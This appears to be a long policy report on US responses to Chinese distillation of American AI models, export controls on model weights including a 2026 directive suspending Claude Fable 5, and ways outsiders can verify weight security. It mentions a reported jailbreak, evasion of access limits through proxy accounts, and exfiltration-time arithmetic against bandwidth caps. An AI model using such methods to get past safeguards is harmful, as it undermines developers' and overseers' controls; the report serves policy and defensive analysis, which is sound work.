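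| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | Knowing involvement in, or benefit from, significant trade-secret theft that threatens national security or economic stability | At least five of twelve listed sanctions |

The Entity List has the lowest threshold. Officials need "specific and articulable facts", but do not have to prove a crime, a trade secret or even a broken contract. According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides by majority vote. Just Security argues that the campaigns disclosed in February 2026 already appear to meet the standard.

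The International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorizes emergency sanctions. An existing order on cyber-enabled theft might cover distillation, but it provides only for a full asset freeze. Just Security therefore recommends a new order that would let officials begin with milder measures, such as barring American cloud companies from selling training capacity to a developer on the Entity List. Officials could also freeze the assets of individual researchers or of the proxy services that supply accounts.

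The 2022 act has the hardest test to meet, because officials would have to rely on the novel argument that distillation is trade-secret theft. It is also less flexible, because once the President identifies an offender, he must impose the sanctions and cannot hold them back as leverage in negotiations. Its main advantage, according to IAPS, is that it covers anyone who gave "significant financial, material, or technological support" to the theft, which could include proxy services.

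### What would a listing cost Moonshot?

Being added to the Entity List would have a limited effect on a company like Moonshot. It wants advanced chips and access to leading models from American companies, but export controls already restrict the chips and Anthropic already refuses to sell it access. A listing would still make export licences harder to get. In January 2026 the administration began to consider sales of two powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to Chinese commercial buyers case by case. If a buyer were on the Entity List, officials would presume that the licence should be denied.

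Listing a company may add little to existing restrictions. In November the government listed Megaspeed and six affiliates over suspected diversion of AI chips to China. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, said the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's processors, because it omitted a designation that extends the restrictions to goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagreed, because other rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made and the listing adds a presumption that license applications will be denied. On either view, most of the restriction comes from chip controls that also apply to unlisted companies.

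Chinese developers also rent computing power in other countries, and a listing alone would not stop that. They may depend on these rentals more than on any other source of American hardware. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The chip rule of November 2026 targets such rentals, whether or not the developer is listed. Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries, and some have done so within weeks. BIS wrote a rule that automatically covers majority-owned affiliates, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 under a trade truce with Beijing.

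Moonshot's models would remain available in the United States if the government added the company to the Entity List. The list controls what others send to a company, and an American business that downloads published weights sends Moonshot nothing. Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but that seems too strong for weights that are already public. Cloud companies and hosting sites would have to screen their dealings with a listed developer, and some might drop its models to be safe. Emergency sanctions would go much further. They could stop payments and hosting arrangements, and Just Security says they would raise hard questions for American firms whose products run on Chinese open weights.

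Zhipu has been listed for almost two years. It has continued to release models, and according to the September advisory it had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. Zhipu was listed over military work, so giving up distillation would not have got it off the list. Officials could offer Moonshot removal in exchange for giving up distillation, but removal requires a unanimous vote of the committee, so a single department could block it. Moonshot would therefore have reason to doubt that it would be removed even if it complied.

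### Why DeepSeek stayed off the list

The clearest evidence about the government's willingness to act is that it has not carried out a decision to blacklist DeepSeek. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the government had never published the listings. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, the Miami Herald's version of the report, cites two people familiar with the matter and says the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. By then the government had not updated the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). A source said some of the companies still waiting to be listed had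 supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland.

This is only indirect evidence about distillation, because the committee approved listing DeepSeek before Anthropic published its accusations, and did so on the grounds that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services, according to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*. But officials had met the legal test and won the vote, and the listing was still stopped for diplomatic reasons. If the government would not list DeepSeek for helping the Chinese military, it probably would not have listed it merely for breaking Anthropic's terms of use.

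Trump's plan to visit Xi Jinping in Beijing in May probably contributed to the delay. In April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before the trip (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*). The listings were still pending in June, after the visit had taken place.

The administration has risked some confrontation, however. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, including his own start-up. On 16 November it announced further limits on China's access to chips, two days before a summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi were expected to meet. These measures were probably easier to take than listing DeepSeek or Moonshot would be, because Ding's start-up was not a national champion and the chip limits did not single out a developer. Listing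 either company would humiliate one of China's best-known AI developers, and Beijing could hardly ignore that.

### Beijing's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the Kimi K3 accusation by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the statement as the Chinese government's first direct response. Both claims could be true, since distillation can be common even if no Chinese company used it on Fable. But the argument that distillation is widespread does not answer Washington's complaint, which is about fraudulent accounts and evasion. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

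Chinese officials were more flexible in private. In July US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting model outputs could sometimes amount to intellectual-property theft. The regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited by The Straits Times. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection for training. That report rests on one source, but if it is right, the threats have had some effect on developers even without a designation.

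Beijing has less reason to restrict distillation than these talks might suggest, because its industrial policy encourages the technique as a way to put cheap AI into factories. However, Reuters found no government document that instructs companies to distil American models.

### Should Washington go further?

Just Security makes the fullest case for escalation. It argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from distillation and lose almost nothing by it, and that better account security cannot change that. It therefore wants the government to add them to the Entity List first, then issue a new emergency order with limited sanctions, and freeze their assets only if they still refuse to stop. At each stage, the government should state what a company must do to have the measures lifted. IAPS argues similarly, and also wants the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to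 set minimum defences for smaller model providers and cloud platforms, because distillers exploit whichever service is weakest.

Both also make a security argument. Chinese military bodies have bought systems built on DeepSeek's models, so capabilities taken from an American model could end up in weapons planning or surveillance without the original safeguards. This gives Washington a reason to act even if it has no sympathy for Anthropic or OpenAI. The argument is weaker for a developer with no known military customers, and the government would need to show more than that China's army buys AI.

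The most serious risk is that China will retaliate. It could restrict exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, as it has done before, and the United States has little capacity to process the heavier rare earths itself. A measure meant to protect Anthropic could therefore harm manufacturers that need those minerals and have no stake in the dispute. American AI developers would probably suffer less because they do little business in China.

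American users of Chinese models would also object. Many companies have chosen those models because they cost much less than GPT or Claude, and TechRadar expects a backlash if the government lists DeepSeek. A listing alone should not stop companies from running weights they have already downloaded, but full sanctions might force some to rebuild their products. Cloud companies have already complained about the checks H.R. 8283 would require them to perform.

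It is also unclear how much China would lose. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Even if the official is right, sanctions on Moonshot would not undo the release of models it has already published. Other Chinese developers can study those open-weight models and copy their abilities without an Anthropic account.

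The proxy services look like a better first target than the developers. A freeze would make it harder for them to pay American companies or collect money from customers. Few legitimate American businesses depend on them, and Beijing has less reason to retaliate on their behalf than on DeepSeek's. Some would reopen under new names, so officials would have to keep updating the list. Officials would also need to find out who owns each service, which would be difficult without the account and payment records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold.

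## Export controls on model weights

Sanctions and the Entity List target foreign companies, but export controls can also bind an American developer. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It never enforced this requirement and repealed it in November 2026. In June 2026, before the repeal, the department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two most capable models from every customer. No export rule now deals specifically with weights, but any developer could receive a similar letter.

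### What the AI Diffusion Rule covered

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before leaving office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled exports, under classification number 4E091. The rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains that the bureau chose the weights because developers often publish a model's basic design, and a rival can work out much of the rest more easily than it can train new weights. It adds that a thief who has the weights can instantly send copies anywhere in the world.

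The control applied only to closed models whose training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 1 trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just under the threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it over. The threshold measured how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

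Exporting such weights to any destination required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS made an exception for companies based in 18 places it considered low-risk, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The control also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, as King & Spalding notes.

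BIS exempted open-weight models, in line with its general practice. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a bank in Brazil, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them. A licence requirement could not have made weights secret again once they were public. BIS also placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, so foreign users could still query models, including to train their own models on the answers.

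The rule's stated aim was to let companies store the most advanced American weights abroad "only under stringent security conditions". When a company applied for a licence, officials would consider what security the recipient had agreed to provide. BIS also made some licence exceptions depend on security measures, and planned to set conditions for storing weights in countries where it saw a heightened risk of diversion.

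These conditions might have given the government a practical way to enforce weight security, because a company that ignored them could have lost its permission to export. But the conditions covered only copies held abroad, so they would not have required a developer to secure weights kept in a data centre in Virginia.

### Repeal after 18 months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime.

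The replacement took 18 months, during which the weight control remained in the regulations, although officials had promised to ignore it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says companies were unsure which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid, because some repeated older guidance.

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The new rule removed classification 4E091 and the provision on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS wrote in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

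### What controls a transfer of weights now

A developer no longer needs an export licence merely because a file contains the weights of an advanced model. Unpublished weights probably still count as technology under the general export regulations, in the residual category for items that the control list does not name. Companies can send such items to most destinations without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, buyers on the Entity List, and certain weapons and military-intelligence uses.

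If this reading is right, an American developer could sell its closed weights to an ordinary Chinese company that is not on the Entity List. Leading developers are unlikely to want to, because the buyer could become a competitor. The repeal probably matters more for developers that keep copies of their weights on servers abroad to give foreign customers faster service. They can now choose a data centre in Malaysia, for example, without meeting any BIS conditions on weight security.

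The November rule restricts the chips instead. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not legally buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, says this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

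BIS has tried to close some obvious ways around the limit. It adds up the computing power a restricted customer gets from linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between two buildings. If a foreign data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use. An operator that starts renting chips to a Chinese company after the chips arrive also needs permission. Operators that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

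BIS added separate licence requirements for shipping chips to the United Arab Emirates and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirements for the last five countries have an exception for recipients based in the United States. BIS exempted data centres from the limit on remote access if they serve restricted customers only with systems that recommend products or content.

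Supplying a model to a Chinese company could still trigger a licence requirement for the chips used. Holland & Knight reports that BIS's requirement also covers computing power rented to a customer outside China who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s and supplies models to a company in Shanghai, the exporter of those chips may therefore need a licence, though the start-up would not need one for the weights.

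The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law authorises the whole rule. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, and has told companies that broke it to report themselves. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim as a retroactive prohibition, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote computing.

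### The Fable 5 letter

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model is essentially a version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users, with safeguards added for public use. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, attributes the letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

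Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. By its account, the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said a demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Officials may have had evidence they did not share, but Anthropic said it had received only a verbal description.

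The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. HSF Kramer says Anthropic worked with officials to address their concerns instead of suing, but does not identify a specific change that satisfied them. According to RUSI, the White House and Anthropic had begun working on a framework for judging how serious a flaw in a model is. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an attempt to comply.

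The reported concern in these events was that customers could misuse the model, which had little to do with how well Anthropic guarded its weights. Anthropic did not mention any allegation that someone had taken them.

### Was it an "is informed" letter?

BIS can require a new licence without publishing a regulation, by telling a single company in writing that it needs a licence to send a particular product to certain buyers or places. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the requirement applies once BIS has informed the company. Nvidia has received such letters about selling its chips to China. The November rule gives BIS a similar power over exports of chips that might end up in a restricted data centre.

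The law firm HSF Kramer discusses the Fable letter as part of BIS's growing use of this tool. This is the firm's interpretation, since Anthropic's statement calls the letter only an "export control directive". It is plausible because the letter applied immediately to one company and two products.

The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. RUSI quotes almost the same words as the justification for the directive. The act also allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. But it provides for public comment when officials identify such a technology, and Anthropic could have argued that officials skipped that step by sending a letter three days after a product launch.

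Anthropic could also have argued that using Fable is not an export. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. That could justify restricting foreign engineers who work with Fable's weights or code, but a customer who types a question receives only an answer. BIS itself had said in the Diffusion Rule that it was placing no new restrictions on this kind of access. The government could reply that some answers, such as instructions for breaking into a network, are sensitive technology. But that would better justify blocking those answers than barring every foreigner from the model.

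### A published rule and a private letter

The Diffusion Rule and the letter differed in almost every respect that matters to a developer trying to plan.

| | Weight control in the Diffusion Rule | Fable 5 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to comply | 120 days from publication | 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer |
| Who had to comply | Every exporter of closed weights above the threshold | Anthropic |
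| What it restricted | Sending weights abroad | Use of two models by foreign nationals |
| Explanation | Published reasons and a public comment period | No details of the security concern, according to Anthropic |
| Duration | 22 months in the regulations, never enforced | 18 days, with immediate effect |

Developers would have struggled to challenge either one in court. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the law that lets courts review federal agencies' decisions. A company can still claim that officials exceeded their powers under the act or violated the Constitution. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the Fable directive, but the government lifted the restrictions within days and can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

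A published rule gives companies and foreign governments time to lobby against it. Both protested the Diffusion Rule, and the new administration dropped it before anyone had to comply. Anthropic had no chance to lobby before it turned off its models.

### Flexible, but hard to plan for

The best argument for letters is that they are fast. If officials discover that a new model helps people break into power stations, they cannot wait months for public comments while foreign intelligence services use the model. A letter can also restrict one dangerous model without burdening the rest of the industry, and the government can withdraw the letter as soon as the developer fixes the problem. The Commerce Department lifted the Fable restrictions in 18 days but took 18 months to repeal a rule it had already abandoned. Publishing the reasons for a restriction might also teach attackers how to get around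 the safeguards.

Developers reply that they cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen. Anthropic gave the government an early look at Fable, and American and British government testers helped probe the model's safeguards before launch, but the company still had to withdraw it three days after release. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

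A foreign hospital or bank that builds its software around an American model also needs to plan for the possibility of losing access overnight, without explanation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might let a developer keep serving Americans after another letter, but its foreign customers would still lose access. RUSI objects more generally to deciding firm by firm without published criteria, because each company then has to negotiate alone with a government that may also be its customer.

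The case for letters is convincing in a real emergency, but much weaker when the evidence is a verbal account of a jailbreak that, according to the developer, revealed only what other models could also find. The government could make letters more predictable, and keep most of their speed, by publishing in advance what kinds of flaw justify one. A letter could also expire after, say, 30 days unless officials give the company written reasons for extending it. The Fable restrictions would have ended before that deadline, so it would not have constrained the government in this case.

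## How outsiders can check weight security

The AI Diffusion Rule would have set security conditions for some companies that stored American weights abroad, but officials would still have had to check whether those companies met them. Any promise to protect weights raises the same difficulty, because a developer knows far more about its own defences than a regulator, customer or court does, and it has an incentive to describe them favourably.

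Outsiders can read a developer's statements, inspect its buildings, try to break in, or use cryptographic proof from its chips to check what software they are running. All these methods leave gaps. Specialists mostly rate the strength of a developer's defences on a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024.

### Five levels, each set by an attacker

To build the scale, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government officials and security staff at leading AI developers. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and raiding a building with armed men. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method that defence was meant to stop.

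| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, limits on who can open sensitive files, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive action, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes the weights usable but hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
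| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in most of their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker at SL5, the top level, to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national-security agencies.

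An auditor cannot simply certify that a developer has reached a level. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted on cutting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

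A developer could therefore adopt every measure on the SL4 list and still face reasonable doubt about whether those measures would stop a foreign intelligence service. It could also do almost everything right and lose its weights through one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

### Where developers stand, and what has leaked

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, rates the security of leading AI developers as broadly equivalent to SL3. If that is right, the developers should be able to stop criminals and most insiders, but not a determined state. Outsiders would find this estimate hard to check. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate of the developers' level and noted that it was "not publicly stated anywhere".

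Some incidents give reason to doubt even SL3. Google took nineteen months to notice Linwei Ding's uploads, though these included no weights and Google may have improved its monitoring since. The newsletter also lists two reported lapses at other companies, though neither report describes a theft of weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

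RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Anyone who legitimately holds a copy of the weights can post it online, so a leak does not require a break-in.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft up to December 2025, but that is only weak evidence that developers' defences work. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND says most advanced attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts it consulted said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

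### From a company's word to a break-in test

The easiest check is to ask the developer, but self-reporting has had poor results in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Department of Health and Human Services at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient records. When the department began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let its contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found that some had not even set up multi-factor login. Outsiders who rely on a self-report have to trust the developer completely. Self-reports are useful mainly because they put a claim on record, which can matter later if the claim turns out to be false.

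Outsiders can learn a little more by reading a developer's policies and security plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which twelve developers say how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a developer that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%. These scores cover risk management in general, not only security. A reviewer with access to internal plans could ask better questions, such as where every copy of the weights is, but would still have to trust that staff follow the plans.

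An audit compares practice with a written standard. The auditor interviews employees, checks computer settings and asks to see the list of people who can open the weights. This can expose a rule that nobody follows, but it can miss anything the standard leaves out or the auditor's tools don't detect. In the payment-card industry, as Mitch and colleagues report, researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to check merchants missed known vulnerabilities. Some merchants received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

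AI developers also have no settled standard to be audited against, and their security policies draw on a mix of general ones. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from leading developers. They present its requirements as additions to a widely used federal catalogue of security controls, so auditors would recognise the format. But the draft is only version 0.1 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Outsiders also have to trust the auditor's skill and independence, which is harder when the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

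In adversarial testing, a hired team tries to break in. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to imitate an insider. For SL4 it adds repeated attempts to extract the weights. A successful attempt proves that there is a weakness, but an unsuccessful one proves much less. Suppose that each test has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. The flaw survives three independent tests with probability

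0.7³ ≈ 0.34,

or about one time in three. Real tests may do worse, because teams with similar methods tend to miss the same flaws.

A commercial team also cannot use some of the methods a state can, such as blackmailing an employee or tampering with equipment before delivery. Testers from the National Security Agency might come closer. According to Mitch and colleagues, government teams already offer free tests to defence contractors. Whoever does the testing, outsiders must trust that the developer did not exclude its weakest systems.

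### Monitoring and signed proof from a chip

Audits and tests only describe a system on the days they are done, and a developer could introduce a new weakness the next day. Continuous monitoring records logins, file transfers and changes to settings as they happen, and can alert an overseer. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, relies partly on automated scans of this kind.

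Monitoring works only where the developer has placed sensors, and only if somebody reads the results. An intruder may also alter the logs, so RAND's SL4 measures include protecting them in hardware. Outsiders have to trust whoever controls the sensors and decides which alerts to pass on.

Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the developer's staff, because the chip itself provides the evidence. It typically works like this:

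1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip never reveals.
2. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software loaded onto it.
3. An outside verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with its key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

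The random number stops a cheat from replaying an old answer. If the check succeeds, the verifier knows, without needing to see the weights, that a genuine chip was running the approved software, such as a program that never releases unencrypted weights.

This is strong evidence that the chips are running approved software, but it doesn't show that the weights are secure. Every chip in a data centre could pass the check while an engineer kept another copy of the weights on a laptop. The approved software could also contain a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to extract data, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

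They describe other gaps in the chips on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected area of a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC removes the need to trust that processor, but new security features take years to reach the market. Chipmakers also don't design their commercial protections to resist physical attacks. Finally, outsiders must trust the manufacturer and its factories, because someone who altered the chip during production could bypass every other protection.

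RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported a related technology, confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside protected hardware. In mid-2024, RAND considered it a major improvement that would soon be feasible but was not yet ready for production.

### A promise that an auditor can test

A developer could promise a fixed cap on how much data per second can leave the isolated network where it keeps its weights. An auditor could measure compliance with that cap, but not with a promise to use "industry-leading security." Thiergart and colleagues propose such a cap and want hardware to enforce it, so that it would still hold if an intruder took over the software.

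Suppose that a model has 1 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, or 8 bits. The whole file is then 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could send it out in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours.

At 1 megabit per second, it would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days.

The thief would have to use the entire connection for those 93 days, and the developer's staff would surely notice that nothing else was getting through. A thief who used only 1% of the connection to avoid notice would need about 25 years. But a thief might accept a less precise copy with 4 bits per parameter, which would cut the 93 days to 46. The developer should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

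A low cap also limits legitimate use. At 1 megabit per second, a connection can send about 31,000 tokens of text each second, assuming 4 bytes per token. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, it can serve about 600 people at once, which might be enough for a research team but not for a public chatbot. A cap of 100 megabits per second would serve about 60,000 people, but a thief could copy the weights out within a day.

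This trade-off helps explain why RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that uses its best models for its own research. They suggest saving capacity by processing results inside the isolated network, for example by removing a model's written reasoning before sending out its answer.

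An auditor could check the cap in five steps:

1. Trace every cable and wireless link out of the network, including backup and maintenance connections, and confirm that the cap covers their combined traffic. Ten separate links of 1 megabit each would reduce the 93 days to about nine.
2. Examine the device that enforces the cap. The auditor should find out whether hardware really sets the limit, who can change it, and whether one person can do so alone.
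3. Send out a file of random data and time it. One gigabyte should take about 2 hours and 13 minutes at 1 megabit per second. The auditor should repeat the test from several machines at once.
4. Compare the device's count of outgoing data with other network records from the past few months.
5. Check the register of removable drives and look for copies of the weights elsewhere.

The auditor should also return without warning, because a developer could remove the cap after the first visit.

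Even a perfect cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The one-terabyte file in this example fits on a pocket-sized drive. Under the draft standard, large transfers between sites go on encrypted drives, so an auditor has to check how staff handle them. The cap also does not protect copies that the developer keeps at another site or gives to a partner, and it cannot prevent a customer from distilling the model from its answers.

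A bandwidth cap gives almost no protection to algorithmic secrets. At 1 megabit per second, 100 kilobytes of source code would leave in less than a second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these secrets. It proposes a separate five-level scale for them, based mainly on dividing them up so that few people know a complete method.

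### What inspectors do in other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied what makes security rules work by examining seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear power, dangerous chemicals and health records. They identified four necessary elements: an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for non-compliance. When one of these was weak, more organisations failed to meet the requirements.

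| | Nuclear power | Chemical facilities, until 2023 | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Requirements | Safeguards that a plant must have to get a licence | 18 security objectives, which each site could meet in its own way | Some fixed rules, plus safeguards based on each organisation's risks |
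| What officials do | Collect reports of security events and inspect plants with repeated or serious problems | Review each high-risk site's security plan and help to improve it | Carry out random audits and investigate breaches and complaints |
| What can follow a bad finding | Fines, published violations, and suspension or loss of the licence | A plan to correct the faults | A correction plan, and criminal penalties for wilful violations |

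The nuclear regulator has the most powerful sanction, because a company cannot run a reactor without a licence. The health department has far less control, because it oversees more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators, or one for about every 17,000. Officials have been unable to enforce the chemical programme's rules since 2023, when Congress let the underlying law expire. Even before that, an independent review found that the programme had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

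Inspectors in these industries usually give an organisation time to fix a problem, and save penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. Sometimes the government also changed the rules, as when the Defense Department, after the disappointing audits of 2019, began to require independent assessments from many contractors before they could win work. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime produced the best security, because organisations publish so little about how well they protect themselves.

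Leading AI developers would be much easier to cover than hospitals because there are so few. Sixty inspectors would be enough to assign five to each of twelve companies. But they would lack a sanction like the nuclear licence. Mitch and colleagues sketch a regime that Congress could create to fill this gap. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the Diffusion Rule used, would face regular audits and government break-in tests. They would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and correct critical failures within 30 days.

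A developer that failed to correct the worst violations could face a fine starting at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day of delay. The proposal would cap the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. A rich company in a close race might decide to pay the fines, so the regulator's power to halt training or deployment would probably matter more.

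### Letting inspectors in without letting secrets out

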